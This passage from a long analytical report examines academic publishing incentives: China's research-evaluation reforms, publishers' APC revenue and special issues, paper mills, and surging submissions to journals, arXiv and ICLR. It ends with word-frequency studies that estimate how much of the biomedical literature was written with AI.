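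These numbers are doubtful. The seven kinds of misconduct differ greatly in seriousness, yet the share admitting to each was between 46.7% and 50.6%, so respondents who admitted to one usually admitted to nearly all of them. Some may have ticked the same column throughout without reading the questions. Doctors who had taken a course on research integrity also had about four times the odds of reporting misconduct, which is strange unless the course taught them to recognise it.

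Surveys elsewhere have found far lower rates. *Dishonesty and research misconduct within the medical profession* cites a 2000 survey in which 5.7% of British hospital consultants admitted to misconduct, including listing authors who had not earned authorship. It also cites a meta-analysis in which about 2% of researchers admitted to altering or inventing data. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of Chinese hospitals that found a rate of about 40%, with improper authorship the most common offence. That suggests the problem is real, even if the newer survey's figure is too high.

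None of this evidence isolates the effect of quotas. Of the doctors Chen and colleagues surveyed, 62.9% agreed that flaws in quantitative evaluation were a cause of misconduct, but between 62% and 66% also agreed with each of the other explanations listed. To measure the effect of quotas, researchers would have to compare similar doctors at hospitals with and without quotas.

### China's ban on cash rewards

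In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that the order also barred them from hiring or promoting researchers solely on their paper or citation counts. Papers in the Science Citation Index had been the standard measure in Chinese evaluation, but they were no longer to be a direct basis for awarding professional titles, according to Xinhua's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system in universities* (2020).

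Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) found in *China's Research Evaluation Reform* that 16 of the 31 provincial-level governments wrote their own documents to carry out the reform, while the others forwarded the ministries' text. None of the 16 offered an alternative way to judge researchers. Some universities got around the ban by awarding points for each paper and converting them into salary at the end of the year. Meanwhile, the education ministry kept promoting the Double First-Class programme, which uses publication indicators to select universities for extra funding.

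Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 papers in the Web of Science database in 2020. That total is weak evidence of the ban's effect, since many of those papers must have been under way before it. Later figures are more useful. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's output in Scopus rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. It calls this a 54% increase, but its counts imply 117%. Adjusted for field and year, citations to papers without foreign co-authors rose from 15% below the world average to about level with it.

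Output kept growing after the ban, and its quality, at least as measured by citations, did not fall. Output might have grown even faster without the ban, but the ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group of Chinese universities for comparison. A sharper test would be whether output slowed more at universities that had paid large bonuses than at those that had paid little.

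Misconduct is no easier to assess. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites the survey of hospital doctors as a sign that integrity problems have persisted since the ban, and suggests that pressure from the Double First-Class programme may be one reason. But the survey asked whether doctors had ever committed misconduct, so some of what they admitted could predate 2020.

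China has continued to change its rules. *Funding focus moving away from journal fees* (Li, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University now asks academics for up to five works that best represent them, and that the main national science funder requires at least 20% of the representative papers from projects funded since 2025 to appear in Chinese journals. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences stopped using public money to pay the APCs of 30 international journals. Only Tsinghua's change directly reduces the reward for an additional paper, since the other two mainly affect where researchers publish. All three are too recent for there to be much evidence of their effects.

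### Pledges and shorter lists

Outside China, reform has relied more on voluntary commitments. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions not to judge individual papers by the journals they appear in. Zhang and Sivertsen see China's policy as part of the same movement. But DORA is mostly about journal prestige, and a university could stop using impact factors while still counting papers. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, make a broader commitment to assess research mainly through expert judgement, with numbers in a supporting role. The 2025 Stockholm Declaration calls for academics to regain control of publishing and for institutions to reward quality over quantity.

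These are promises about how institutions will behave. A long list of signatories shows that the principles are popular, but hiring decisions and publication records would have to change to show that they work. Lim and colleagues found that most promotion policies still use publication counts, which suggests that institutions still have much to change. However, the finding covers a single point in time, and the share may have been higher before DORA.

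Limits on how many papers an applicant may list are more concrete. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, introduced one in 2010, and Tsinghua's limit of five works follows the same idea. Such a limit removes the reward for a sixth paper only if the committee ignores unlisted papers, which any member can look up online. A limit on grant applications also doesn't affect a separate promotion rule that requires ten articles.

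Romania is a rare case where output fell after criteria became stricter. *Two scholarly publishing cultures?* (2024) describes Cernat's analysis of reforms in 2016, after which researchers focused on high-impact journals, published less in conference proceedings and produced less overall. But the government was also cutting research funding, which could explain much of the fall.

### Old estimates and cheap papers

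Most of this evidence predates the widespread use of AI to write papers. Butler's data end in 2000, and Franzoni and colleagues' end in 2009. The Thai and Chinese publication figures run to 2025, so they include the first years of widespread AI writing, but they don't separate AI-assisted papers from the rest. Apart from the study of *Science*, the studies of output count only published papers, so they miss any surge in submissions that journals rejected.

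The older studies show that authors respond to rewards, but the size of the response could be very different now. Suppose a university raises its bonus from $1,000 to $1,500. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance then brings an expected $750 instead of $500. If writing the paper takes $600 worth of the author's time, the higher bonus makes it worth writing. If AI cuts that cost to $20, the paper was already worth writing at the old bonus, so the increase makes no difference.

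However, the same increase could now bring in much weaker papers. A paper with a 1.5% chance of acceptance would earn $15 on average under the old bonus and $22.50 under the new one, so it becomes worth writing if it costs $20 to produce. When papers were expensive to produce, no plausible bonus would have made it worth writing. The response to rewards could therefore be smaller or larger than in the older studies, depending on how many such papers authors could produce and whether they would bother to submit them.

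## What publishers earn from volume and what it costs them

Extra submissions add to the published record only if publishers accept them. Much of the evidence on publishers comes from before 2023, when language models wrote few papers, so it shows how publishers benefited from publishing more papers without AI.

### Income from APCs

Publishers rarely disclose what they collect in APCs. Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*, multiplied each journal's list price by the number of open-access papers it published that year. They estimated the 2025 total at $3.74 billion, four times the 2019 total after adjusting for inflation. Five publishers (Elsevier, Springer Nature, MDPI, Wiley and Frontiers) received 87% of it.

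| Publisher | Estimated APCs in 2025 | Growth in APCs since 2019 | Growth in open-access papers since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | $1,003 million | +638% | +628% |
| Springer Nature | $860 million | +212% | +172% |
| Wiley | $494 million | +340% | +324% |
| All 14 publishers | $3,736 million | +303% | +238% |

MDPI and Frontiers, which publish only open-access journals, together took in roughly $900 million. Across all 14 publishers, the average fee rose from about $2,600 to $3,100 in 2025 dollars. If it had stayed at the 2019 level, the growth in open-access papers would still have produced 78% of the increase in income.

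However, many of these papers would have appeared anyway, in journals funded by subscriptions. Elsevier's open-access output rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2025, but its total output grew by only 41% between 2016 and 2022. Most of its new APC income therefore probably came from papers that subscriptions would once have paid for. Libraries have encouraged this change by signing "transformative agreements", which combine subscriptions with open-access publishing for their researchers. Some of these contracts set the price by the number of papers, while others base it on the library's past subscription spending. Under the second kind, an extra paper may earn the publisher nothing until the contract is renewed.

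A publisher can also raise income without publishing more. MDPI's output fell by 17.4% between 2022 and 2024, but its estimated income stayed at about $620–630 million a year, so its average fee rose by about a fifth.

The estimates assume that everyone pays the list price. In an earlier German comparison that Matthias and colleagues cite, list prices were 20% above actual payments on average, and a similar gap here would bring the 2025 total down to about $3.1 billion. But the total leaves out Taylor & Francis, one of the largest publishers. Two of the paper's authors have a financial interest in a lawsuit over APCs against four of the publishers, although the team has released its data and code for others to check.

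Article processing charges (APCs) are still a minority of income at Elsevier, the biggest publisher. Cumming (2026), in *The Revenue of Finance Journals*, puts Elsevier's total revenue from scientific, technical and medical publishing at about $3.4 billion in 2023. Cumming also estimates that where journals charge submission fees, the fees typically bring in only 10–15% as much as APCs, so even these journals depend mainly on income from the papers they accept.

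### Special issues and fast acceptance

Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, counted the papers in journals indexed by both Scopus and Web of Science. The total rose from 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, while the number of new PhDs grew far more slowly. MDPI accounted for about 27% of the increase, Elsevier for 16% and Frontiers for 11%.

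Elsevier grew by adding journals and publishing slightly more in each. MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi relied on special issues, for which a journal invites papers on a theme and often puts a guest editor in charge.

| Publisher | Growth in papers, 2016–22 | Share in special issues, 2022 | Days from submission to acceptance, 2022 | Rejection rate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | +1,080% | 88% | 37 | 40% |
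| Frontiers | +675% | 69% | 72 | 48% |
| Hindawi | +139% | 62% | 83 | 74% |
| BMC | +73% | 10% | 162 | – |
| Elsevier | +41% | – | 134 | 71% |
| PLOS | −23% | 1% | 198 | 59% |

Publishers define rejection in different ways, so Hanson and colleagues put more trust in changes at one publisher than in comparisons between publishers. MDPI's rejection rate fell by 8 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while Frontiers' rose by 14. These changes explain little of the growth in output. MDPI's acceptance rate rose from about 52% to 60%, which by itself would have raised output by 15%. Its output rose nearly twelvefold, so submissions must have increased about tenfold. The same calculation for Frontiers gives an increase in submissions of about tenfold. Both publishers grew mainly by attracting more papers, which they could solicit through special issues.

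Standards may still have fallen within special issues. At both MDPI and Hindawi, journals with a larger share of special-issue papers had lower rejection rates. Most publishers also accepted special-issue papers faster than ordinary ones. At MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi, acceptance times became shorter and more uniform. Efficient administration could explain the shorter average, but it is harder to see why it would make the times more uniform, since some papers need a new experiment and others need only a few corrected sentences.

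PLOS and BMC also charge APCs, but they published few special issues and took more than five months to accept a paper, so a publisher that charges APCs doesn't have to grow this way. PLOS is a non-profit and BMC is commercial, so the profit motive doesn't neatly separate the two groups either.

Frontiers' output fell by 29.7% in 2023, and Matthias and colleagues estimate that its APC income dropped from $298 million in 2022 to $182 million in 2024 before partly recovering. Open-access output at the 14 publishers still rose by 41% between 2022 and 2025, and Elsevier overtook MDPI as the largest earner of APCs.

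### Hindawi

Hindawi, a commercial open-access publisher, was already expanding its special issues when Wiley bought it in 2021, and their growth had become much faster in 2020. Special issues carried about 26% of its papers in 2016 and 62% in 2022. Given its total output, these shares imply that special-issue papers rose from roughly 4,000 to 24,000 a year, while ordinary papers rose from about 12,000 to 15,000.

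Paper mills took advantage of the special issues. Hanson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, which found that papers in Hindawi's special issues were more likely than its other papers to show signs of paper-mill activity. Hindawi's reported rejection rate was 74% in 2022, slightly higher than Elsevier's, and had risen since 2020. A journal that receives enough bad papers can reject most of them and still publish thousands, as in the dilution example.

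Wiley retracted thousands of papers and shut down 19 Hindawi journals. In December 2023, Retraction Watch reported that Wiley would stop using the Hindawi name and that revenue had fallen by $18 million. At an article processing charge of $2,000, $18 million is the income from 9,000 papers, almost a quarter of what Hindawi published in 2022.

Matthias and colleagues find no corresponding dip in their estimates of Wiley's APC income, but the affair may still have been expensive. Their estimates are based on paper counts and list prices, so they leave out the cost of investigating papers, and growth elsewhere in a company of Wiley's size could hide the loss of a few journals.

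Hindawi earned its fee when it accepted a paper, but the losses from bad papers came years later. By then, the owners who had built up the special issues had sold the company to Wiley, which had to deal with the retractions and lost the Hindawi brand.

Wiley incurred the cost partly because the papers were fraudulent. A journal has no grounds to retract a paper that is correct but trivial, and no investigator will expose it. If AI lets authors submit many such papers, publishers could collect the fees with much less risk of a similar cost.

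### Megajournals and bought citations in mathematics

Mathematicians publish relatively few papers and cite each other sparingly, so a little manipulation can distort their statistics. The International Mathematical Union (IMU) and its applied counterpart, the International Council of Industrial and Applied Mathematics (ICIAM), set up a working group to examine the problem. The group's report, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), blames in particular the article processing charge (APC) and the demand for numerical measures of research.

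The working group's concerns include megajournals, which publish thousands of papers a year. MDPI's *Mathematics* published more than 6,000 papers in 2023, while zbMATH Open, a database that tries to cover the whole field, reviewed about 120,000. The journal has over 1,000 people on its editorial board, and the group estimates its revenue at about 10 million Swiss francs a year. The group argues that no journal can maintain high quality at this volume. Its evidence is a series of scandals and retractions, which shows that some megajournals have failed but does not prove that all of them must.

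The report's most striking example comes from the list of "Highly Cited Researchers" compiled by Clarivate, which runs Web of Science. The 2019 list had 89 names in mathematics. China Medical University in Taiwan had 11 of them, more than any other institution, although it had no mathematics programme. Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles had three each. This count is not a general ranking of mathematics departments.

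The list matters to universities because the Shanghai ranking uses it. China Medical University fell from the ranking's top 300 in 2022 to its top 500 in 2024, after Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list. The working group links the fall to the loss of the university's listed mathematicians, which is plausible, but other parts of its score could also have changed.

Self-citation is one way to get onto such a list. The median highly cited mathematician got 12.9% of their citations from their own papers, compared with 6.9% for the 1,000 most-cited mathematicians in a database curated by specialists and 0.2% for winners of major prizes. Only five of the 89 highly cited mathematicians had won one of those prizes.

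The report also describes brokers who email mathematicians a list of papers and offer a fee for each citation. In *Beating Back Fraud in Mathematics* (Jones, 2025), Ilka Agricola, who led the working group, says one of her PhD students needed less than half an hour to find a channel selling papers, authorship and citations. She also says universities pay researchers between $10,000 and $100,000 a year to list the university as a second affiliation. The working group doesn't show that the 11 researchers at China Medical University did any of this. Their presence at the top of the list is better evidence that the list measured mathematics poorly than that any of them cheated.

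A bought citation has to appear in some paper, so the trade in citations creates demand for papers that nobody intends to read. Established mathematics journals usually don't charge authors, and Agricola says she would pay an article processing charge (APC) only if she were in dire need of publications. People in that position are a natural market for journals that do charge. Agricola estimates that nonsense, fake and AI-generated papers in predatory journals now outnumber serious papers in mathematics. Neither the interview nor the report includes a count to support this, and her estimate combines fake papers with AI-generated ones, some of which may be correct.

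Clarivate restored mathematics to its list in November 2025 after changing its method. Agricola agrees that the fraudsters are gone but still considers the list a poor guide, noting that it omits Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians.

### Handling costs and delisting

One defence of APCs is that they must also pay for the papers a journal rejects. If handling a submission costs $150, as in the earlier break-even example, a publisher with MDPI's rejection rate spends $250 for each paper it publishes, and one with Elsevier's rate spends about $520. Both amounts are small next to an average fee of $3,100. At a journal that accepts only 5% of submissions, the figure is $3,000, so the defence is much stronger for highly selective journals than for large ones that accept half of their submissions.

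Checking for fraud adds to publishers' costs. According to Agricola and colleagues, Wiley reportedly spent substantial resources dealing with fraudulent submissions to Hindawi, and responded by piloting an AI service to detect paper-mill products. Springer has been working on similar checks. Software can screen more papers at little extra cost, but staff need more time to investigate suspicious papers as the number of cases grows. Hanson and colleagues want publishers to disclose their revenue and operating costs, which would show how much of each fee goes to this work.

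Publishers that accept too many bad papers also risk having their journals removed from an index. In March 2023 Clarivate removed a number of journals from Web of Science, citing threats to the integrity of the scholarly record. One was MDPI's *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, which published nearly 17,000 papers a year. At $2,000 each, that many papers would bring in about $34 million. A removed journal loses its impact factor, and many authors can't use a paper in an unindexed journal to claim a bonus or promotion, so they have good reason to submit elsewhere.

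MDPI's and Frontiers' output fell after the removals. Matthias and colleagues suggest a link, but they also mention paper-mill scandals and criticism of special issues, and the timing isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Frontiers was already rejecting a larger share of papers before 2023, so it may have shrunk partly by choice. Comparing removed journals with similar ones that stayed in the index would better show how much removal harms a journal.

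An index can delist a journal for fake papers, manipulated citations or failing to follow its stated scope. However, as with retraction, delisting would be harder to justify for a journal whose papers were correct but minor.

### Incentive and motive

Some critics accuse particular publishers of deliberately trading quality for money. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) calls MDPI probably the most predatory publisher and describes its special issues as a marketing tool. Its authors also complain that MDPI special issues rejected their work three times. Those rejections give them a grievance and are hard to reconcile with the idea that MDPI accepts anything for a fee.

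Hanson and colleagues offer better evidence that publishers want volume. They found that publishers advertise their total number of papers in annual reports and press releases. They also cite earlier work showing that publishers used growth in output to argue for higher subscription prices.

A publisher can want more papers without wanting worse ones. MDPI became less strict while Frontiers became stricter, even though both depended on article processing charges. Showing that managers knowingly lowered standards for money would require evidence such as internal acceptance targets or records of staff overruling editors who wanted to reject papers. The income estimates show that publishers earn more from extra papers, which is enough to support the commercial part of the critics' argument. If weak papers are accepted because editors are overworked, the publisher still collects the fee.

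### Price limits set by funders

Funders ultimately pay many of these fees, so they can reduce the reward for publishing more papers. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would limit the publication costs its grants can cover from the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In the announcement, *NIH to crack down on excessive publisher fees for publicly funded research*, it complained of publishers that charged as much as $13,000 for a single paper. NIH then asked for comments on several options.

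The limit on APCs was slow to take effect, and *Simulating potential APC caps on NIH-funded articles* (2026) still treats it as a proposal. In August 2026, near the end of the fiscal year, Shaw advised Northwestern University researchers in *Ready to Publish?* (2026) that federal rules still allowed grants to pay APCs, but warned that a proposed change could stop federal grants from paying any publication costs.

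Another federal policy has been pushing researchers towards APCs. Since the end of 2025, authors with federal funding have had to make their papers freely available as soon as a journal publishes them. They can do this for free by depositing their accepted manuscript in a public repository, but Shaw reports that relatively few journals allow this immediately, and that some publishers insist on paid open access instead. The rule could add $104 million a year to the cost of NIH-funded work, according to an estimate reported in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds* (Twenter, 2026). That would be under 3% of the APC total for the 14 publishers.

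A cap on the fee per paper might even encourage journals to publish more. FABBS (2025), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, warned NIH that publishers might accept more papers to make up for lower fees, and that cheaper journals might raise their prices to the cap. A journal that published 100 papers at $3,000 each would need to publish 150 at $2,000 to earn the same. It would once have struggled to find 50 more papers that its reviewers would accept, but AI makes such papers easier to produce.

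If each grant had a limit on its total publishing spending, every APC would leave less for the next paper. Authors would have some reason to combine small results or choose a journal that doesn't charge. A complete ban on paying publication costs from grants would go further, but universities could still pay through their agreements with publishers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' ban on paying APCs is much narrower, because it covers only 30 journals.

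## Counts of submissions to journals, conferences and preprint servers

Journals, conferences and preprint servers have reported sharp rises in submissions, particularly in 2026, but the increases vary widely. Submission counts are a rough measure of how many papers people write, because one paper can be submitted several times.

### Journals

Journals on the ScholarOne platform received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Dahl, after a 17% rise the year before. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) gives the platform's 2025 total as 3.86 million. If a quarter of those arrived between January and March, a 33% rise means roughly 320,000 extra manuscripts.

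Hansen also reports that submissions grew by only 7% over the whole of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 17% growth in the first quarter. If submissions in 2024 were spread evenly over the year, submissions in the last nine months of 2025 were only about 4% higher than a year earlier. Either growth slowed sharply after March 2025 or the two figures cover different sets of journals. One strong quarter is therefore a poor basis for predicting growth over the whole of 2026.

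A platform's count also rises when a publisher moves its journals there, and neither Dahl nor Hansen says whether the 33% increase compares the same journals in both years. Newly added journals probably don't explain the whole increase, because submissions to journals that receive more than 1,500 a quarter still rose by 20%, and few journals of that size are likely to be new to the platform.

Submissions grew 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025. Dahl points out that honest growth in developing research systems could produce this pattern, and so could authors sending low-effort papers to the journals least able to screen them. Some of the growth may also be a statistical artifact. If a journal that usually receives 15 submissions a quarter got only ten in early 2025, it would fall into the smallest group, and its return to normal would look like 50% growth. A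 journal that joined the platform halfway through the quarter would have the same effect. Chance matters much less at a journal with 1,500 submissions, so the gap between 81% and 20% probably overstates how much harder the surge has hit small journals.

Editors have been rejecting more papers without review. In 2022 they desk-rejected 1.69 papers for each one they accepted, and in 2025 they desk-rejected 2.49. Over those years desk rejections rose by 72% and all decisions on submissions by 43%. Dahl treats this as a reasonable sign of falling quality, but overstretched editors might also be desk-rejecting papers they would once have sent to reviewers. These figures end before the jump in early 2026.

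They also imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%, so most of the extra submissions were rejected. Many of the extra submissions could be resubmissions. If every rejected author kept trying other ScholarOne journals until one accepted the paper, the 43% rise in decisions could come from only 17% more papers, each submitted more times. If nobody resubmitted, there would be 43% more papers. The actual increase must be somewhere between the two, and ScholarOne could narrow the range by matching titles and authors across its journals.

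Submissions to some journals have grown much faster than those to the platform. *Learning, Media and Technology*, which covers education and digital media, received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and about 1,300 in 2025, and its editors expect more than 2,000 in 2026. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, takes these figures from an editorial by Ben Williamson and his co-editors. Chatbots in classrooms also gave researchers in this field much to write about, so the journal's growth is a poor basis for estimating growth in other subjects. The editors describe their publisher as "very content with the increase in copy", as the income figures would suggest. The World Bank's *Weekly links July 31* mentions that the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, have also noted a large increase in submissions since the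 launch of ChatGPT.

### arXiv

Preprint counts are a more direct measure of how many papers people are writing, since an author has little reason to post the same paper twice. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's counts for three Septembers.

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
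| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

At the earlier pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so nearly 16,000 were above the trend. This roughly allows for growth that began before AI, but it doesn't identify the AI-assisted papers. Many of the 24,700 could be AI-assisted too, and some of the 16,000 could come from new researchers or a fashionable subject. Three counts are also too few to show when the acceleration began. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, despite a new submission cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

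Growth was uneven across fields. arXiv found that submissions in its artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's cap, gives the same figure for cs.AI. If each paper counts in only one category, the others together must have grown somewhat less than twofold, because arXiv as a whole grew 1.96-fold. Part of the rise in cs.AI may also reflect changes in how papers are categorised, since a paper on language models could go under cs.AI or one of several neighbouring categories.

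The near-doubling outside cs.AI is probably the more informative result, because researchers in most of those fields gained better writing and coding tools in 2024, but not a new subject. Boboris says, without giving a number, that open-access repositories are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author. This is closer to what the critics claim than a rise in total submissions would be.

More papers need not mean more research. 闻 notes that arXiv complained of thin papers with a very narrow scope, and of "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several papers and submit each separately. A study split into three papers adds three submissions to arXiv's count instead of one.

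The monthly count may also leave out papers that arXiv's moderators turned away. In March 2026, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page (2026) gave a running total of 2,980,812 submissions. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had imported from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available to read, so the total seems to count only papers that arXiv posted. If the September figure follows the same rule, the moderators had more than 40,363 papers to deal with that month. Boboris reports that September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every four or five papers.

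### Machine learning conferences

In machine learning, the main conferences review full papers and have much of the prestige that journals have in other fields. ICLR's official fact sheet compares its last two conferences.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Accepted papers | 3,704 | 5,357 | +45% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |
| Area chairs, who oversee the reviews | 823 | 1,634 | +99% |

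ICLR accepted 27% of its 2026 submissions. In its retrospective on that year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the conference rejected 8,408 after review. That left about 13,450 papers whose authors could submit them elsewhere. Some may well have gone to ICML, another leading machine learning conference, which met in July. 陈 (2026), in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, reports that ICML's 536 spotlight papers made up 2.2% of submissions, which implies about 24,000 submissions. Adding the two conferences' totals would count many papers twice, and adding arXiv's would count some a third time.

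In a post explaining the rules for 2027, ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could play a substantive role in it. They worry more about recent submissions from people who may not understand the work. About 20% of the papers submitted in 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference, and around 40% of those papers had an author who had submitted more than one of them. The organisers expect the share of papers without a qualified author to be much higher in 2027.

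The organisers say the conference desk-rejected a quarter of this group and accepted the papers it reviewed at about half the rate of those with an author on the programme committee. The first figure doesn't fit well with the retrospective. The group was a fifth of 19,525 papers, or about 3,900, and a quarter of that is about 975, but desk rejections for the whole conference total 779 in the retrospective. The organisers may have used different definitions in the two posts. They also say that many papers in the group were excellent, so the absence of a qualified reviewer is a weak test of any single paper's quality.

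On 20 September 2026 the AI researcher Denny Zhou posted that the 2027 conference had received more submissions than all previous years combined. Hiemstra (2026) gave the number as 60,000 in a Mastodon post that included a screenshot of Zhou's post. According to the screenshot's description, it contains a table listing 55,972 submissions for 2026, nearly three times the official number.

Different definitions of a submission can't account for a gap that large. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, an independent set of tables, adds up accepted, rejected, withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. Adding up the same categories in ICLR's retrospective gives 19,584, almost exactly the official total. The 55,972 figure is more likely to be the running total since 2013. If so, the official counts for 2025 and 2026 make up 31,128 of it, leaving a plausible 24,844 for the twelve earlier conferences.

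If so, Zhou was claiming more than about 56,000 submissions for 2027. But he posted on 20 September, between ICLR's deadlines of 18 September for abstracts and 25 September for full papers. Most of the entries must therefore have been abstracts, and authors can register an abstract without ever finishing the paper. The conference had also introduced limits on submissions per author. Its organisers flag papers over the limit at the abstract stage and randomly reject the excess once the full papers are due.

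The organisers gave no total for 2027 in their post on the new rules, so the number of full papers is uncertain. If a third of 56,000 abstracts were never followed by a full paper, about 37,000 papers would remain, nearly double the 2026 total. A large increase is very likely, but the 60,000 figure is not a reliable count of papers under review.

### Economics

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, examined whether submissions in economics have exploded in a similar way. He gathered data from economics and finance conferences and from journal editors, and found a much less dramatic rise than talk among academics suggests. Growth was clearest in working papers, drafts that economists circulate before publication, and even there it varied between outlets. In June he argued that the number of economics papers had not exploded, but by September the latest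 counts of working papers showed substantial growth.

Goldsmith-Pinkham estimates that between a quarter and half of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer of 2026. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't always lead to a surge in submissions. Authors may have spent some of the time they saved on improving their papers or on other parts of their job.

He explains the contrast with machine learning by arguing that AI researchers gained a huge set of new questions along with the tools, while economists mainly gained the tools. Data can also be hard to get in economics. He suggests that the habit of presenting and defending work in front of colleagues makes it harder to submit a paper one barely understands. He contrasts this with an account of interviews about ten desk-rejected ICLR submissions, in which only one group of authors answered all the questions. As he acknowledges,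 those ten papers were hardly typical, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is at ICLR.

Submission fees could be another reason. Many economics and finance journals charge them, while posting a working paper usually costs nothing. If the fees were deterring weak submissions, one would expect working papers to increase while journal submissions grew only modestly.

It is also what one would expect if the surge hadn't reached the journals yet. Economists often present and revise a working paper for months or years before submitting it, so drafts written with the tools of 2026 may not arrive until 2027 or later. Comparing journals that charge fees with similar ones that don't would help separate these explanations, as would tracking how many 2026 working papers are eventually submitted.

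### Reviewers

Reviewers were already scarce when the extra submissions arrived. Dahl says that reviewers' response rates were falling before the surge. A reader commented under his article, citing the previous year's report on peer review, that researchers' availability to review fell by almost a third between 2018 and 2024. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the decline.

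If reviewers accept a third fewer of their invitations, editors have to send 50% more to find the same number of reviewers. With 33% more submissions as well, editors would need to send twice as many invitations, assuming they still sent the same share of papers to review. That gives them a strong reason to desk-reject more papers, which is another reason not to assume that the rise in desk rejections reflects a fall in quality.

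The share of review invitations that researchers accept can fall even if they review as much as before. Someone who receives 12 invitations a year and writes six reviews accepts half of them. If editors send 18 invitations and the person still writes six reviews, the rate falls to a third. Finding out whether people have become less willing to review would require counting the reviews each person completes across all the journals they review for.

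Conferences can require authors to review, which most journals can't. ICLR bases this duty on how many papers an author submits, but from 2025 to 2026 its reviewers grew by only 18% while submissions grew by 68%. Submissions per reviewer rose from 0.63 to 0.90. At four reviews per paper, the average load would have risen from 2.5 reviews per reviewer to 3.6. The actual load in 2026 was probably higher, because the fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers but, according to the retrospective, only 18,054 wrote the 76,139 reviews behind the decisions, or 4.2 each.

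A fifth of ICLR's papers come from teams with nobody qualified to review, so the conference can't count on newcomers to share the reviewing, as they did in the *Science Utopia?* simulation. There were roughly 3,900 such papers in 2026, and their authors could supply no reviews. At four reviews each, the papers would have needed about 15,600, minus any that desk rejection made unnecessary.

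## Studies that detect AI text and link it to output

Researchers can't tell from submission counts whether the extra papers come from authors who use AI, and authors often don't disclose AI use. Researchers therefore look for traces of AI in the wording. Some estimate how common AI text is across thousands of papers. Others use an AI-text detector, software that estimates how much of a single text a language model wrote.

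### Words that suddenly became common

Language models overuse certain words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025) searched for such words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024, and compared the result with the actual share. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", which was already a common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

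Nearly all the words that jumped in 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, so new topics are unlikely to explain the rise as the pandemic did for "lockdown". If an extra 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential", authors probably used AI on at least that many. Combining words detects more of these abstracts. A group of 291 rare words gave a minimum of 13.6% for 2024 and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4%, so Kobak and colleagues settled on 13.5%.

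This was far too low, as two of the same researchers later showed with a colleague. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The gap is 17 percentage points. But a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap misses them. Only the other 67% of abstracts could gain the word, so the AI-assisted share must be at least 17/67, or 25%. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the expected one:

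AI-assisted share ≥ (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

The minimum equals the true share of AI-assisted texts if every such text contains the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used groups of words so large that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, and took the highest reliable minimum as an estimate of the true share. They found signs of AI-assisted writing in 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025, and in 68% of abstracts. A paper counts towards the 89% if its authors used AI in any of the main sections, even for light editing.

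The estimated share of papers written with AI depends on how people would have written without it. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 words. In 2022, 83% of papers contained at least one of them, and in 2025, 95% did, which gave an estimate of 68% for 2025. If researchers had picked up these words from reading AI text, so that 90% of papers written without AI contained one, the same data would imply only 50%. Authors who avoid words like "delves" make the estimate too low. Surveys suggest that the high figures are about right. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

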